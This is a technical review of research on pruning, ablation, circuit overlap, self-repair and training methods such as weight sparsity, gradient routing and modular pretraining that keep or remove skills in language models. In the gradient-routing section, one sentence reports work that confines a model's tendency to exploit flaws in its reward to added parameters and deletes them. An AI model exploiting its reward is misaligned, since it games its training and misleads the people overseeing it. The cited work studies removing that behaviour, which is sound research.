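Researchers have usually calibrated pruning on C4, a collection of web text. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) found C4 reliable but not the best choice. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) reports that the choice of calibration data has large effects on sentiment classification and easy science questions, but small effects on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

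*Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects at 60% sparsity. The table shows the share of its original scores that Llama-3.1-8B kept after pruning with SparseGPT. "General" covers word prediction and trivia questions.

| Calibration data | General | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 web text | 60.7% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| MetaMath, a mathematics collection | 46.2% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
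| Mixture with extra code | 58.1% | 59.8% | 21.8% |
| Equal mixture of four kinds of text | 59.7% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

Calibrating on web text almost eliminated the ability to write code. Calibrating on the equal mixture preserved about half of that ability and lowered general ability by only one point. Both models kept the same number of weights, so a lack of capacity alone can't explain the loss of coding ability.

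Much of this difference probably comes from how SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights. With Wanda, which uses calibration data only to choose which weights to remove, the equal mixture raised code retention from 1.3% to just 14.7%. But on Qwen2.5-7B, code retention with Wanda rose from 8.7% to 46.1%, so the choice of weights can matter a lot. These results could all occur without shared weights, because calibration data would also matter if each ability had its own weights.

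Studies disagree about which abilities pruning damages most. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning performance declines most gradually, while the ability to answer questions from stored knowledge fails abruptly. But *Think Before You Prune* (2025) describes reasoning models as especially sensitive to pruning. Differences between the tests may explain the disagreement, since choosing between given answers takes fewer correct steps than writing out a full solution.

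### Explanations that don't need superposition

*Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* attributes the fragility of stored knowledge to a lack of redundancy. Redundancy could also explain why pruning harms larger models less. When Sun and colleagues removed half of the weights with Wanda, LLaMA-65B lost 0.3 points on the seven tasks, while LLaMA-7B lost 5.8. But interference could produce the same pattern if features overlap less in wider models, so the effect of size doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

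Large activations explain at least part of the damage from magnitude pruning. A small weight on a very large input can carry a strong signal even if it serves just one feature.

Pruning may also weaken signals throughout a layer. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) reports that better selection of weights lowered perplexity, and that also compensating for lost signal strength along each input dimension lowered it further. In the earlier example, dividing the pruned neuron's reading by 0.93 would restore feature a to full strength, but it would also slightly enlarge the error caused by interference from the other features.

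Small errors can also build up across layers. Suppose each of 26 layers adds an error equal to 5% of the signal, and later layers pass it on unchanged. If the errors point in random directions, the total is about 25% of the signal, but if they all point the same way, it is 130%. Wanda prunes the layers in order and measures each layer's inputs after pruning the earlier ones, so its scores reflect the earlier damage, but Wanda does not repair that damage.

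Errors that grow from layer to layer could explain why magnitude-pruned Gemma 3 failed so suddenly. Its perplexity rose from 333 at 30% sparsity to 4,472 at 40% and more than a million at 50%. Such errors would produce this jump whether they began as lost signal or as interference between features.

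## Why does removing one component harm other abilities?

Pruning removes parts throughout a model, whereas ablation removes only a few, chosen because one task seems to depend on them. This makes harm to other tasks easier to trace. Li and Subramani measured this harm for six tasks in five open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: two versions of Gemma 2, two of Llama 3.2, and Qwen3. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", naming the person who receives something, picking the lettered answer that gives an object's colour, and answering two sets of science exam questions, one easy and one hard.

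### Circuits of components and circuits of neurons

For each task, Li and Subramani first found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. Every prompt had a corrupted partner with a different answer, such as another addition problem. They scored each part of the model by

(change in its activation between the two prompts) × (sensitivity of the correct answer's log-probability to that activation).

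The method estimates how much the answer would change if a part's activation were copied from one prompt to the other. The top 10% of parts by this estimate formed the prompt's circuit, and the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task's circuit. The researchers then set each task's circuit to zero and tested the model on 200 new questions from every task.

They used two scoring methods. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the sensitivity over five points between the two prompts. RelP (relevance patching) calculates it in a single pass, treating attention patterns and normalisation factors as constants.

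| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by deleting a task's own circuit instead of another task's (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| The same, with averages in place of zeros (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Component circuits recur from prompt to prompt, but deleting a task's own circuit harms that task hardly more than deleting another task's circuit does. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recur from prompt to prompt.

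Some results differ greatly from the averages. Under RelP, the two Gemma models had component gaps of about 13 points, while the other three models had gaps between −1.0 and 1.1. The neuron circuit for naming the recipient was not specific at all, since deleting it left accuracy on that task unchanged.

### Circuits that contain nearly every MLP block

The 0.7-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Under EAP-IG, the addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B consists of about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, it includes all 28 MLP blocks. A model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks will probably fail at everything, so deleting one such circuit should do about as much harm as deleting another. High overlap is also unavoidable, because any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22.

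Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with a random set of components from outside it, matched for the number of attention heads and MLP blocks. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B includes 24 MLP blocks and leaves only about two outside it, so no matched set exists. The comparison therefore can't show that those 24 blocks matter more for addition than other blocks.

In a further experiment, Li and Subramani found components that mattered mainly for addition. They took only the components that appeared in every prompt's circuit, then separated those that two tasks shared from those that only one task used. Deleting the shared components did the most harm on every task except addition. Deleting the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, deleting the exclusive components harmed other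 tasks at least about as much as the task that used them.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, whose roles Li and Subramani did not examine. The other three were attention heads:

- A head in layer 4 sent 76% of its attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text. Such heads are known as attention sinks.
- A head in layer 15 sent 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, often to the words that mattered for the task. It gave 34% to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names when the model had to name a recipient.
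- A head in layer 9 divided its attention mainly between the beginning and the body, and paid unusual attention to answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

These heads seem to have general-purpose roles, so deleting them would harm many tasks even if every feature had its own perpendicular direction. But the evidence comes from attention patterns on 16 prompts per task, and a head can attend to a word without affecting the answer.

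### Overlap depends on the unit

Overlap is much lower when measured in smaller units. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits made of connections between components, using ten tasks and five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Half of the tasks tested grammar or word meaning, and half tested reasoning or knowledge. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance when everything outside it took its activations from a corrupted prompt.

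In *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) trained masks that kept 5% of GPT-2's individual weights for tasks such as grammar, category facts and statements about risk-taking. Two of the resulting circuits typically shared 13% to 18% of their weights, compared with 5% for random masks.

The table puts these results on one scale, from 0 (no shared parts) to 1 (identical circuits). The chance levels are the overlaps expected if circuits of the same size were scattered at random over the model.

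| Parts compared | Share of the model in a circuit | Overlap between tasks | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks (Li and Subramani, EAP-IG) | about 10% | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Connections (Hanna and colleagues) | 0.7% to 3% | 0.11 | about 0.01 |
| Weights (Ge and colleagues) | 5% | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.03 |

All three overlaps are larger than random scattering would produce, but that is a lenient standard. If two masks each kept a random 10% of the weights in the same half of the matrices and none in the rest, each would contain 5% of the model. They would share 10% of their weights by chance, rather than the 5% expected if the weights were scattered across the whole model.

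A block counts as shared even if two tasks use different neurons among the thousands inside it. Similarly, Hanna and colleagues found every MLP block in every circuit, but the connections between components overlapped by a median of only 0.11. The median was 0.15 between pairs of grammar and word-meaning tasks.

Most of the connections common to all of Hanna and colleagues' circuits ran from one MLP block to another. They describe this "MLP backbone" as the main source of overlap, but removing it reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10, so it accounts for little of the overlap between a typical pair of circuits.

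The scoring method also matters. On the same prompt, component scores from EAP-IG and RelP had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The choice of corrupted prompt matters too, because a component with the same activation on the original and corrupted prompts scores zero. If both prompts are addition problems, the circuit will tend to exclude components that merely recognise addition. It would include them if the corrupted prompt were about a different subject.

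The amount of overlap between two circuits is also a poor guide to what their shared parts do. When Hanna and colleagues ran one task's circuit on another task, it recovered a median of 11% to 14% of the model's performance if both tasks came from the same half of their list. For tasks from different halves, the medians were 1% and 5%, even though the amount of overlap was similar in both cases.

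### Telling the causes apart

Suppose that deleting a neuron used for task A also harms task B. At least four things could cause this:

- Both tasks use the same feature.
- The neuron carries a different feature for each task, although the features themselves may be perpendicular.
- The neuron writes a feature for task A whose direction overlaps with a feature that task B reads.
- Zero is an abnormal value for the neuron.

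The last cause does not require any sharing of information. If a neuron's activation always lies between 3.9 and 4.1, it varies with the input by at most 0.2, but setting it to zero shifts it by about 4. Later layers that have adapted to its nearly constant value may then malfunction on every task. Hanna and colleagues point out that some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in their layer, and that just rounding these activations can ruin a model. They therefore doubt an earlier study that identified "language" neurons by looking for large differences in activation and then setting those neurons to zero.

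If researchers know the feature directions, three experiments can distinguish every pair of causes. First, they could replace the neuron's activation with its value on an unrelated prompt, which removes its information without using an abnormal value. Second, they could keep the neuron and delete only task A's feature direction from the residual stream. Third, after deleting that direction, they could add a vector that restores task B's original reading but doesn't affect the component that reads task A's feature.

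| Cause of the harm to task B | Ordinary value in place of zero | Only A's direction deleted | Direction deleted, B's reading restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks use the same feature | harm | harm | harm |
| One neuron, perpendicular features | harm | no harm | no harm |
| Overlapping directions | harm | harm | no harm |
| Abnormal activation | no harm | no harm | no harm |

The table assumes a single cause. In practice there may be several, and the size of the remaining harm would then matter more than whether any remains. A value that is ordinary for one neuron can also be unusual in combination with the activations around it.

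Li and Subramani ran a version of the first experiment when they ablated with averages instead of zeros. For components, the losses under the two kinds of ablation had a correlation of 0.97 and the gaps stayed small, so abnormal zeros are unlikely to be the main reason that component circuits lack specificity. For neurons, the gap grew by 4 to 7 points with averages, so some of the harm to other tasks may have come from the zeros.

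### Self-repair

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because later layers often compensate for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair. Researchers measure self-repair as the component's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the correct token's score, minus the drop in that score when they remove the component. If an attention head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

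In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading token's score, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

The effect is less regular for single heads on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that compensation was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, and that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

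They traced part of it to the rescaling of the residual stream before the output. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and rescaling multiplies everything by 1.02. The score then changes by

0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21,

less than half of the expected 0.5. By a rough estimate, rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers.

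A few neurons also contributed. If a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 without any new mechanism switching on.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such standing opposition explains self-repair in general. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the difference between "true" and "false". Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons gradually from their value on one statement to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much other directions in the model contributed to the correct verdict. Between the two values, a direction's contribution was close to a straight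 line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is 1 at the original value, 0 halfway between the two, and −1 at the opposite value. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight. If own is 0.2 and γ is −0.8, it contributes −0.6 in the intact model and 0.2 when the signal is gone. An ablation study would record this as 0.8 of compensation.

Of the 81 directions Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between. They then studied the circuit in GPT-2 small that names the person who receives something. Seven of the ten attention heads that their intervention could affect followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

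The same scale shows how drastic an ablation can be. Setting a neuron to v corresponds to

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint of its values on the two statements and Δ is the value on the matching statement minus the value on the original. If the neuron has a value of 4.1 on a true statement and 3.9 on the matching false one, setting it to zero gives a λ of −40 for the true statement and +40 for the false one. The straight line holds only between −1 and 1, so it can't predict what such an ablation does.

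This evidence doesn't show that self-repair has only one explanation. Ahmad and colleagues tested only two tasks, and in the four larger models they chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also describes a response that direct opposition doesn't explain. In Pythia-410M, some heads retrieve information from the context, some suppress copying, and others act as backups. The backup heads took over when the retrieval heads were fully ablated, but not when only the direct path from the retrieval heads to the backups was cut. The backup response therefore depends at least partly on changes elsewhere in the network. The suppressing heads did respond when their direct input was cut.

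Reduced opposition between components can compensate for damage only up to the amount of opposition originally present. In the experiment, as ten retrieval heads were removed from Pythia-410M one at a time, copy suppression fell almost to zero, so reducing it further could offset little additional damage. Removing one component may therefore do little visible harm, while removing several does a great deal. If self-repair protects the target task more than other tasks, it also makes an ablation look less specific than it would without self-repair.

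### Deleting a skill

An ablation that removes one skill should cause a large loss on the target task and little loss elsewhere. Li and Subramani's circuits of neurons come closer to this than their circuits of components. For Gemma-2-2B, they also tried circuits of sparse autoencoder features. They deleted a feature by setting its activation to zero, and left unchanged the part of the residual stream that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. On average, a neuron circuit contained 2,242 neurons and a feature circuit contained 226 features.

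With either kind of unit, deleting the addition circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on addition. When Li and Subramani deleted the circuit for the colour questions or for either set of science questions, the model lost 55% to 72% of its accuracy on those questions. But each of these four tasks also lost an average of 26% to 31% of its accuracy when the researchers deleted another task's circuit. A deletion therefore reduced accuracy on its target task roughly two to four times as much as on a task it wasn't meant to affect.

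Shared neurons can explain little of this harm, at least for addition. The addition circuit has about 850 neurons and shares an average of 25 with each other circuit. The number of deleted neurons doesn't explain the harm either. Li and Subramani's figures imply that deleting a random set of neurons as large as a task's own circuit removes at most about 11% of the model's accuracy on the colour and science tasks. But random neurons may be less active, so deleting them may disturb the residual stream less. For the science questions, part of the average loss also comes from deleting the circuit for the other science test, which is almost the same task.

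If the harm came mainly from polysemantic neurons, deleting features should have been much more specific than deleting neurons, because a good dictionary separates the features that such a neuron mixes. Yet across all six tasks, the average gap between the accuracy a task lost when its own circuit was deleted and when another task's circuit was deleted was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Polysemantic neurons may therefore not be the main cause here, although the dictionaries were imperfect and left up to 53% of the variance unexplained at one layer. The result is compatible with both overlapping directions and a general disturbance that affects every task.

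A fixed list of features can also contain none of the ones a skill depends on. Li and Subramani deleted the 256 features that recurred when the model named a recipient, and its accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead deleted each prompt's own highest-scoring features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts.

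Some skills depend on a large part of the network. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports ablations of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Replacing the five strongest with their average activations eliminated 4.7% of the benefit that GPT-2 medium got from repeated text. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a wider group of 443 of the model's 1,024 heads eliminated 97.1% of the benefit, while removing the same number of other heads eliminated 2.9%.

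The wider group therefore matters for copying, but removing it can do much more than stop the model from copying. In one model, the ablation eliminated the benefit of repetition and raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which typically leaves the correct token with less than 1% of its former probability. Ordinary text also contains repetition, so part of this increase comes from the intended loss of copying. Measuring the loss separately on passages with no repeated phrases would show how much of the increase comes from damage to other abilities.

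## Can training keep circuits apart, and at what cost?

If shared dimensions cause the damage that follows when circuits are removed or joined, training a model's circuits to share fewer dimensions should reduce that damage. Testing this requires a baseline, because deleting a model's knowledge of biology will harm its knowledge of medicine even without interference. A model trained without any biology text shows how large this unavoidable loss is. Only harm beyond that level can come from how the original model stored its knowledge.

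Keeping circuits apart should also have a price, since sharing lets a network hold more of them, at least in theory.

### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After each training update, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all weights in use and gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a feature over many coordinates or neurons.

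The sixteenfold reduction in circuit size is an average over 20 tasks, in each of which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a single coordinate that a component reads or writes. One neuron detects the opening mark, another distinguishes single marks from double ones, and an attention head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The models still did the tasks when Gao and colleagues fixed everything outside the circuits at its average value, but fixing only the circuits' own nodes badly damaged performance.

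Some sharing remains in weight-sparse models. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. A circuit that counts nested brackets runs through six channels with 283 connections. Other tasks may use these nodes for the same feature, which would be reuse rather than interference. But Gao and colleagues report that concepts in the more complex circuits are often spread over nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* supports this comparison, reporting that far more of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time than in dense models.

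With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser shrank its circuits but raised its prediction loss. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduced both circuit size and loss. Even so, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because of hardware. An H100 graphics processor performs about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units, which scattered nonzero weights have to use. Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable dense ones.

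### Small circuits can be misleading

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on children's stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks and a less consistent advantage on a third. But the search that finds these circuits can produce circuits that work differently from the model.

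Drori first looked for a circuit to perform an absurd task. After a prompt such as "when rita went to the woods," the circuit had to predict "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for predicting "she" or "he". Choosing which parts to keep had created an ability, as it had in the speech model with random weights.

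Circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. In one circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the prompt, whereas in the full model the same head attended mainly to the name. Some nodes also changed meaning, including one that was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the circuit.

The clearest failure came from prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The search prompts always named one male and one female character, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender, which is correct, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times on one model, and 77 runs reached the target loss. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the 77 circuits gave it a probability near zero.

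Drori blames the search and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. A commenter on the post replied that averages had usually given smaller circuits in their own experiments. Drori concedes that averages might have given more faithful circuits, at about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task.

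Circuit size is therefore a doubtful measure of how well a model separates its tasks. Drori's comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of sparse weights. The dense model had a residual stream of 128 dimensions, while the sparse models had 1,024 to 4,096, and the extra dimensions alone could reduce superposition. A more direct test would be to delete one task's circuit from a sparse model and measure the harm to other tasks, using a dense model of the same width as a control. The ablations by Gao and colleagues measured the harm to the circuit's own task.

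### Confining a skill to chosen parameters

Another approach leaves most of the network dense and separates only a few skills. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) control which parts of a network learn from which data. Ordinary training calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss on an example. Gradient routing multiplies parts of that gradient by a mask, so that text about a chosen subject mainly changes a chosen region. The whole network still takes part in the prediction. After training, the researchers delete the region.

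Researchers routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They then deleted those neurons, trained the model for 32 steps on general web text to repair it, and tried to restore the lost knowledge with 20 steps of training on two virology texts.

| Loss on | Before deletion | After deletion | After both rounds of training |
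|---|---|---|---|
| Virology and related biology | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| General web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

The deletion wasn't selective. It raised the loss on general text by 1.94 nats, more than the 1.69 on virology. A selective effect appeared only after retraining, which repaired nearly all of the general damage but left the virology loss 0.18 nats above the original. Any knowledge that 32 steps of retraining could restore was probably never missing. The other layers had been trained with those 80 neurons present, so deleting them hurt performance on every kind of text.

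Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained the rest of the network to manage without the region. They reserved one attention head and 64 neurons in each layer for the skill they wanted to remove, and treated three kinds of text differently:

- On text labelled as belonging to the skill, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved parameters change.
- On text labelled as unrelated, they set the reserved parameters to zero before the prediction, so the other parameters have to do the work alone.
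- On unlabelled text, training proceeds normally.

They used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given loss on general subjects, the model was worse at biology than models trained on text with the biology articles filtered out. Its general performance matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation.

A high loss could mean that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed, so Shilov and colleagues also retrained the models on biology. Their model needed 350 steps to reach the original biology loss, as did a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model treated with a conventional method that suppresses knowledge after training needed only 50. Most of the biology knowledge had evidently been in the deleted parameters.

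This works even when some of the data is unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the region reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Their gradient measurements supported the explanation that once labelled examples have made the reserved region good at Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes that region too.

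The Wikipedia experiment also shows why the comparison with filtered models matters. A model trained with only the biology articles filtered out had a higher loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment than an ordinary model. No part of the filtered model was deleted, so the higher loss can't come from interference with a deleted part. It comes from missing knowledge that several subjects use.

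Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended the approach from knowledge to behaviour in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They added parameters to a model, confined its tendency to exploit flaws in its reward to those parameters, and then deleted them.

### Modules that can run together

The strongest evidence on joining comes from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added several small modules to each MLP block, one for each restricted subject. With h as the block's input, the output is

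core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …,

where Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Text on a restricted subject always trains that subject's module, and trains the shared parameters only some of the time. On general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes on as well, so the shared parameters learn to work with or without it. Doing this too often harmed performance.

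A model's score is how far through training an ordinary model reaches the same loss, so 0.95 means 95% of the way through. A small model trained on children's stories, with a module for each of four restricted topics, scored 0.94 on general performance, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered text. On topics whose module was on, it scored 0.95, compared with 0.96 with filtering. With only the module for alien encounters on, it scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, close to the 0.65 of a model that had never seen such stories. Both scores are well above zero because general knowledge of English helps with any story.

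The method's results also stayed close to those of filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, apart from an irregular result on the retained subject at the largest size. As the models grew, deletion removed more of the restricted knowledge by this measure, while general performance stayed near that of an ordinary model. Training took as much computation as training one ordinary model, whereas training five filtered models would take five times as much. The modules added at most 10% to the active parameters in the MLP layers.

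Roland and colleagues then switched on all four modules (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) of an 800-million-parameter model at once. Performance on virology stayed about the same as with the virology module alone, although the model had never trained with all four on. For comparison, they trained a separate LoRA update on each subject from a frozen base model. Each update worked well alone, but adding them all together lowered performance in every category. Adding them this way merges task vectors at full strength, so the experiment compares merging with a model built to have its parts combined.

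This result is consistent with the idea that separation protects circuits, but it doesn't show that overlapping directions caused the LoRA losses. The modules have their own neurons and weights, but they all write to the same residual stream, and training doesn't require them to write in perpendicular directions. The shared parameters were also trained with each module active, while the frozen base model could not adjust to the LoRA updates. Roland and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for the difference. A useful control would be to train the LoRA updates with others randomly switched on. If their sum then worked as well as the modules do, joint training would explain the modules' advantage better than separate weights would.

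Gradually turning a module down from full strength to zero removed the model's knowledge of that module's subject and left general performance unchanged, unlike the first deletion by Cloud and colleagues. Training can evidently make a module removable even though it shares the residual stream with the rest of the model.

Less direct methods of separating circuits have worked less well. Roland and colleagues cite an experiment by Golechha and colleagues, who trained networks to form clusters of neurons with few connections between them. The circuits became smaller but no more specialised. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested whether skills are kept apart in Command A+, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. The test disabled groups of 16 experts that were unusually active on mathematics,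 code, general text or one of three languages. A group counted as modular if disabling it harmed its own subject more than disabling random experts did, and harmed every other subject no more than a third as much as its own. Most of the apparent modularity disappeared under this test.

### Looking for separable parts in ordinary weights

Parameter decomposition leaves the model unchanged and tries to write its weights as a sum of simpler parts, each used on only some inputs. In the attribution-based method of Braun and colleagues, from the same paper as their network of 50 neurons, the parts must add up to the original weights, the few parts that matter most for an input must reproduce the model's output on it, and each part must be simpler than the whole.

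Deciding which parts matter is difficult for much the same reason that Drori's circuits went wrong. One of the method's developers pointed out in a reply to Drori that someone removing many parts at once can choose parts whose effects cancel, and so get almost any result from the rest. The later stochastic method therefore removes random subsets of the supposedly unneeded parts during the search, and a newer version removes the subsets that do the most harm. Both treat a part as unneeded only if the output survives these removals.

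Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, work with gradients instead of weights. For each input, they calculate which change to the weights would move the model's output towards its output on another, randomly chosen input. They then look for candidate circuits, which are directions in weight space chosen so that each input's gradient can be reconstructed from only a few of them.

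They first applied the method to the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions. The method found five parts, one for each feature, but the reconstruction had an error of 19%, which they attribute to interference when several features are active. Moving the weights along one part's direction mainly changed the output for that part's feature and slightly changed the output for features that overlap with it.

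In that network each weight serves only one circuit, which is unlikely in a language model. Their second toy network therefore has to output random mixtures of its inputs, which makes circuits share weights. They call this circuit superposition, and use the term for any circuits whose directions in weight space are not perpendicular. They report that the method recovered the intended circuits almost perfectly across their toy networks. Their results on real models are preliminary, and moving the weights along a circuit's direction doesn't always switch the circuit off, because a gradient describes only small changes to the weights.

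### A better description or a separate circuit?

Finding the parts of a shared network doesn't make them separable. Arora and colleagues found circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that were about a hundred times smaller when they traced the activations of individual neurons instead of the output of the MLP block. They didn't change any weights, so the tasks shared just as much of the network as before. Gao and colleagues used the same units for both models, so their sixteenfold reduction reflects a difference between the models. They also trained sparse models to match the activations of a dense one. Changing one node of such a sparse model and translating the change back to the dense model altered which quotation mark the dense model predicted. Like neuron-level tracing, this improves the description of the dense model without changing its circuits.

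A better description can still make removal more precise. Take the two updates from the earlier merging example, in which task A adds 0.5 to all four weights of a layer and task B adds 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. If these are the layer's only weights, their sum is

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1 | 0 |
| Second output | 0 | 1 |

Setting the top-left weight to zero halves the signal for both tasks. But if a decomposition recovers the two original matrices, subtracting task A's matrix removes task A completely and leaves task B unchanged. This works because the tasks use perpendicular directions, even though they share every weight.

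If the input directions of tasks A and B overlapped by 0.5, and their output directions did too, subtracting task A's part would lower task B's reading from 1.25 to 1, even with a perfect decomposition. Later layers that had adapted to a reading of 1.25 would then need further training.
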